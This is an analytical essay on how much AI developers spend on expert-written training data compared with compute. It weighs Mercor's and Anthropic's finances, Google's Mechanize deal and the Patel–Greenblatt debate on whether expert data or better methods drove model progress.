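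According to the same announcement, Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. Those salaries don't include pay for Mercor's experts, who are contractors, so the ratio doesn't show that models have largely replaced the experts.

If inference costs Mercor three times as much as salaries, and both have to come out of the 30–40% of billings it keeps, inference can take at most 22.5–30% of billings. Contractors receive 60–70%, so experts would still cost at least twice as much as inference. This limit is rough, because Mercor could exceed it by running at a loss and its split with contractors may have changed since July. Still, the figures fit a company that uses models heavily to help its staff find, manage and check experts.

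### What Google wanted from Mechanize

Google's reported talks with Mechanize, the company that warned developers against buying cheap RL tasks, are another sign of how much developers value skilled task builders. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* covered reports that Google was negotiating a deal worth over $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and get a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The money might go partly to the founders, other staff and investors, so the figure is neither a purchase price nor a valuation. Mechanize's most recent funding round, earlier that year, had valued the company at $500 million.

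Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays reporting by Business Insider. Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved there too. The recruits work mainly on mid-training. Mechanize expects to keep operating under a new chief executive. IT之家 doesn't give a final price, so the $1.5 billion is still only the figure from the talks.

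The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who writes with Kourabi) cited the reported price as evidence that good expert data is worth a lot. He was debating Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel is an investor in Mechanize.

The price makes little sense as a payment for existing data. At Mechanize, one engineer takes about a week to build a task, from the idea to the grader. If all 35 people had done nothing else since the company started in April 2025, they would have built about 2,400 tasks by August 2026. Google would be paying more than $600,000 per task, when even an especially complex software task usually costs at most about $20,000.

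Google was probably paying mostly for the people and the tools they use. In 2025 it reportedly spent about $2.4 billion on a deal for the founders and technology of Windsurf, a coding-tool company, so it pays this kind of price for coding talent in general. Still, the Mechanize staff are experts in where frontier models fail and how to build graders that are hard to cheat. They use that expertise to design tasks as well as to make single items. The deal therefore supports Patel's view that expertise is valuable, but it does not show that developers need to buy large amounts of expert-written data.

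### Why two cost estimates disagree

Estimates of how much developers spend on data compared with compute differ widely. Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025) that data labelling costs 3.1 times as much as training compute. In the 2026 debate, Greenblatt guessed that developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, but said he didn't know exactly.

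Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared it with the cost of the compute for the final training runs of top models released that year, naming GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. They left out the cost of earlier experiments and of building data centres, but counted revenue from all of the labelling companies' customers, including any who had no model on the list or wanted data for other purposes.

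Greenblatt was talking about total spending by a frontier developer, which includes experiments, failed runs and possibly the cost of serving customers. Both estimates could be right. Suppose data costs 3.1 times as much as the final runs, and those runs use a share $f$ of all compute. The ratio of compute to data spending is then

$$\frac{\text{compute}}{\text{data}}=\frac{1}{3.1f}$$

| Share of compute used in final runs | Compute spending for each dollar of data |
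|---|---|
| 2% | $16.10 |
| 5% | $6.50 |
| 10% | $3.20 |
| 20% | $1.60 |
| 32% | $1.00 |

Both estimates can hold only if final runs use between 1.6% and 3.2% of compute. A rough check suggests that this range may be low, at least if compute means only research and training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below $10^{26}$ FLOP. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to do that much computation, at a cost of $175–210 million at the rental prices Tramel uses. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as the company's compute spending on research and development. A single run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost 4–5% of that, though a smaller share of the 2026 total if Anthropic's spending on compute has grown. Several runs in a year could still bring the share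 to 10%, which would mean that compute costs only about three times as much as data.

Anthropic's accounts also give an upper limit on its data spending. Its total expenses for 2025 were expected to be about $9.7 billion, including around $2.7 billion for running models for customers. Subtracting that and the cost of training compute leaves $2.9 billion for salaries, data and everything else. Even if Anthropic had spent all of that on data, training compute would have cost 1.4 times as much.

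A more realistic guess starts from a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. If data cost $1 billion, training compute cost about four times as much, and all compute nearly seven times as much. For compute to have cost 10 to 20 times as much as data, Anthropic would have to have spent only $340–680 million on data, even counting the compute that served customers.

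OpenAI is larger, but its accounts show even less about data spending. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked audited statement that puts OpenAI's total costs at $34 billion in 2025. Close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, though some of those payments may have been for other things. If all the payments to Microsoft were for compute, Greenblatt's ratio implies that OpenAI spent between $850 million and $1.7 billion on data.

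The next table collects these comparisons. Its last row compares compute spending by OpenAI and Anthropic with the sum of the $2 billion in sales that Scale AI expected for 2025 and Mercor's late-2025 revenue rate of about $500 million.

| Comparison | Data | Compute | Compute divided by data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling companies and final runs, 2024 | 3.1 units | 1 unit | 0.3 |
| Anthropic, training compute, highest possible data spending | $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion | 1.4 |
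| Anthropic, training compute, assumed data spending | $1 billion | $4.1 billion | 4.1 |
| Anthropic, all compute, assumed data spending | $1 billion | $6.8 billion | 6.8 |
| Two data sellers and two developers, 2025 | $2.5 billion | About $24 billion | About 10 |

The last row is very rough. It leaves out Surge AI and smaller suppliers on one side, and Google, Meta and every Chinese developer on the other. Scale AI may also have missed its forecast after losing customers. But in every comparison that includes experiments, developers spend more on compute than on data.

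That gap may be widening. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic spent this evenly over ten years, the annual cost would be 40 times what all of Mercor's customers together were paying in mid-2026.

Zhu and Kang also estimate what human data would have cost for two individual models, rather than what anyone paid. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 samples in RL, and its training compute cost about $500,000. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they compare $360 of compute with about $60,000 for 600 annotations. Both compute figures cover only the last stage of training and leave out the cost of the model that training started from.

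Zhu and Kang's growth figure needs similar care. They report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. If the whole industry's sales had grown 88-fold, they would have been tiny in 2023, even including those of Scale AI, which sold about $870 million of services in 2024. Zhu and Kang say the figure mostly reflects Mercor's growth from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

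### Whether experts or better methods drove progress

Patel and Greenblatt debated whether AI systems that do AI research could soon produce several years of progress in one year. Patel doubts this, partly because he thinks the need for human expertise would hold them back. He attributes much of the progress since GPT-3.5 to an industry that paid experts to turn their judgement into RL environments and worked examples. He argues that improving GPT-3.5's coding without these experts would have been very difficult.

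Greenblatt accepts that experts matter but thinks other changes mattered more. Developers learned which RL environments to build and how to structure them, and they now use huge amounts of AI labour to build them. He thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't have made a huge difference.

Patel and Greenblatt could both be right, because Patel is asking what would have happened with almost no experts and Greenblatt is asking about a quarter as much expert data. A developer might need some experts to find out what a good tax memo looks like, but gain much less from the next thousand memos.

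Coding is a less convincing example for Patel than it seems. Experts wrote the code and tests in public repositories, but AI developers didn't have to hire them. With SWE-smith, one researcher spent about 20 hours making 50,000 tasks from such code. So coding shows how much models can gain from human expertise, but not how much of it developers need to buy. Finance or law would be a better test, because fewer of the files and finished documents are public and programs can't check most of the results.

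Greenblatt's case is strongest in pretraining. Patel brought up the experiment he was then running with the student Jerry Han, with newer texts and newer recipes. Greenblatt replied that most improvements in web datasets come from learning how to filter text rather than paying experts to write it, and the work on FineWeb-Edu supports him.

His argument is less secure for office work. People still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, according to Kourabi and Dylan Patel, and even WorkForge needs blueprints from professionals. This makes it hard to divide the credit between experts and tools. If a company buys four times as many expert hours and better tools make each hour ten times as productive, it gets 40 times as many tasks. The tools increase output more than the extra hours do, but they would produce nothing without experts.

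Greenblatt also argues that direct spending on data isn't growing very fast. Mercor's growth from about $500 million to $2 billion in less than a year is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive because Mercor took customers from competitors and gained others outside the frontier companies. Measuring the growth properly would require figures on each developer's data purchases, which none of the large American companies publishes.

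He also argues that most labelling needs good general judgement rather than more expertise than the model has. The preference-label experiments partly support this, since model labels often worked about as well as crowd labels, but those tasks were mostly summaries and everyday conversation. The audits of difficult questions found many errors that reviewers without the right knowledge had missed or hadn't had time to find. A generalist could probably say whether a tax memo is clear, but not whether the lawyer has used an outdated rule.

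### What a small share of spending can show

When Greenblatt pointed out that most of the money goes to compute, Patel compared expert data to oil. Oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, he said, but the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt replied that this undermined Patel's argument from the price of Mechanize, because if spending doesn't show how important something is, that price doesn't show that expert data is important. If spending does show importance, he said, compute must matter much more than data.

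Greenblatt is right about that inconsistency, but Patel's point about oil is still valid. Web text is an even better example, since it cost developers almost nothing and no language model could have learned much without it.

What matters is how easily a developer can replace expert data with something else. Suppose a developer spends 5% of its budget on expert data, which is close to Greenblatt's ratio of 20 to 1. A standard formula in economics gives the speed of progress $Y$, compared with its present level of 1, if the developer keeps a share $x$ of the expert data and all other spending stays the same:

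$$Y=\left(0.95+0.05\,x^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The higher $\rho$ is, the more easily compute, AI labour and other staff can replace the experts. (At $\rho=0$, the formula becomes $x^{0.05}$.) The table gives the loss of progress for different cuts.

| How replaceable experts are | 1% cut | 50% cut | 90% cut | No experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily ($\rho=0.5$) | 0.05% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Somewhat ($\rho=0$) | 0.05% | 3% | 11% | 100% |
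| Hardly ($\rho=-3$) | 0.05% | 10% | 73% | 100% |

A budget share is therefore a good guide to the effect of a very small cut, at least if the developer has divided its budget sensibly, but it is almost useless for predicting the effect of a large one. Nobody knows the right value of $\rho$ for expert data, and it probably differs between coding and tax law.

Greenblatt thinks progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having experts make or label individual items. That limit would be a 90% cut for a developer that now spends $1 billion. This more specific claim helps show where he and Patel disagree. A loss of just under 25% falls between the middle and bottom rows of the table, so his estimate doesn't require experts to be easy to replace.

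$100 million is also a lot of money for data, which helps his case. At the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, it would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 RL tasks, in the same range as the 85,000 agent tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2. The same amount would buy far fewer tasks as they get harder. After Mercor's share, it pays for about 630,000 to 740,000 hours of work, enough for fewer than 3,000 tasks if each took 256 hours, as in the earlier example of rising difficulty.

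The 25% figure is a judgement that no experiment has tested. Even if it is right, developers might still buy a lot of expert data, because a company whose progress is 25% slower falls three months behind its competitors every year. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 averaged about $2.4 billion per quarter, so avoiding a delay of nearly three months could be worth an extra $900 million spent on expert data. High spending on experts is therefore compatible with both Patel's view and Greenblatt's.

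This spending shows that buyers expect the data to be worth the price, perhaps because they can't risk letting a rival get ahead. It doesn't show that the data improved their models as much as they hoped. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from individual items, since the same contract may also pay for designing the process and checking the results.

### How far skills transfer

If a model can apply what it learned in one profession to another, developers don't need experts in every field. Greenblatt thinks this already happens. He suspects that most of the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos model look very different from its everyday use, and that a small amount of realistic data makes up for the difference.

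He expects future models to learn on the job much as current models learn from information in a prompt. A developer would train a model in many environments where it has to work out what is going on, learn from feedback and manage limited resources. The model could then start work at a chip factory without having been trained on that factory's data. He cites as an early sign that a model can study a large program for an hour and understand it about as well as a person might after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

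Patel replies that very intelligent people are often ineffective in fields they don't know. He doubts that a bright new graduate could negotiate an agreement with Iran. Greenblatt answers that a quick learner would do fairly well after some time practising and talking to people who know the subject. If so, experts would still have a role, but they might teach the model while it works instead of writing training data in advance.

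Training on Agent World Model's generated environments and on Absolute Zero's coding puzzles improved models on other kinds of task, which supports transfer. Greenblatt adds that Anthropic's models keep improving in mathematics and cybersecurity, though the company doesn't seem to hire large numbers of experts in either field to label data. But outsiders can't see all of its contracts. Both fields also have unusually clear checks, such as a formal proof or a successful break-in, which makes them favourable cases for improving models without many expert labels.

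He also argues that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 even at work that is hard to verify, such as writing essays. But we can't tell whether this progress came mostly from transfer or from the expert data that developers bought for such work during the same period.

Foody, who has an interest in selling the data, points out that professional work requires knowing both how to do a task and how a particular company wants it done. A model might learn much of how to do the task from public text and related tasks. It can't work out a company's unwritten policies from general skill, but it could ask about them or read them in the prompt. For the tax memo, a developer would need to test whether the model asks the finance director the right questions. Training only on complete files may not have given it any practice at this.

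### An experiment on post-training

In the debate, Greenblatt proposed comparing two approaches to post-training. In one, a current model builds the process using the best current methods, web data and a tiny amount of expert work. In the other, the model has large amounts of expert work but must use the weaker methods of 2024. He expects the current methods to do quite well without many experts.

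The two results alone wouldn't show how much experts add to good methods. The developer would also need to train one model with current methods and plenty of expert work, and another with older methods and little expert work. Comparing all four models would show the separate effects of methods and experts, and whether each makes the other more useful. Each model should have the same compute budget, because the developer could otherwise put money saved on experts toward more training attempts.

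Greenblatt notes that if developers use a current model to build the process, it may be hard to produce a model more capable than that one. The current model has also already learned from expert data that its developer bought, so the version with few experts would still benefit from those purchases. Starting from an older model trained without such data would avoid this, but the older model might be too weak to use current methods well.

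To test transfer, the developer could leave one profession out of the expert data. Tax lawyers could grade memos from all four models without knowing which model wrote them. If the model trained with current methods and few experts did as well as the one with current methods and many, even on difficult cases, developers could cut their spending on legal experts with little risk. If the model with few experts wrote clear memos but repeatedly missed the same important exemption, that would show that transfer and AI labour had not supplied some of the knowledge it needed.
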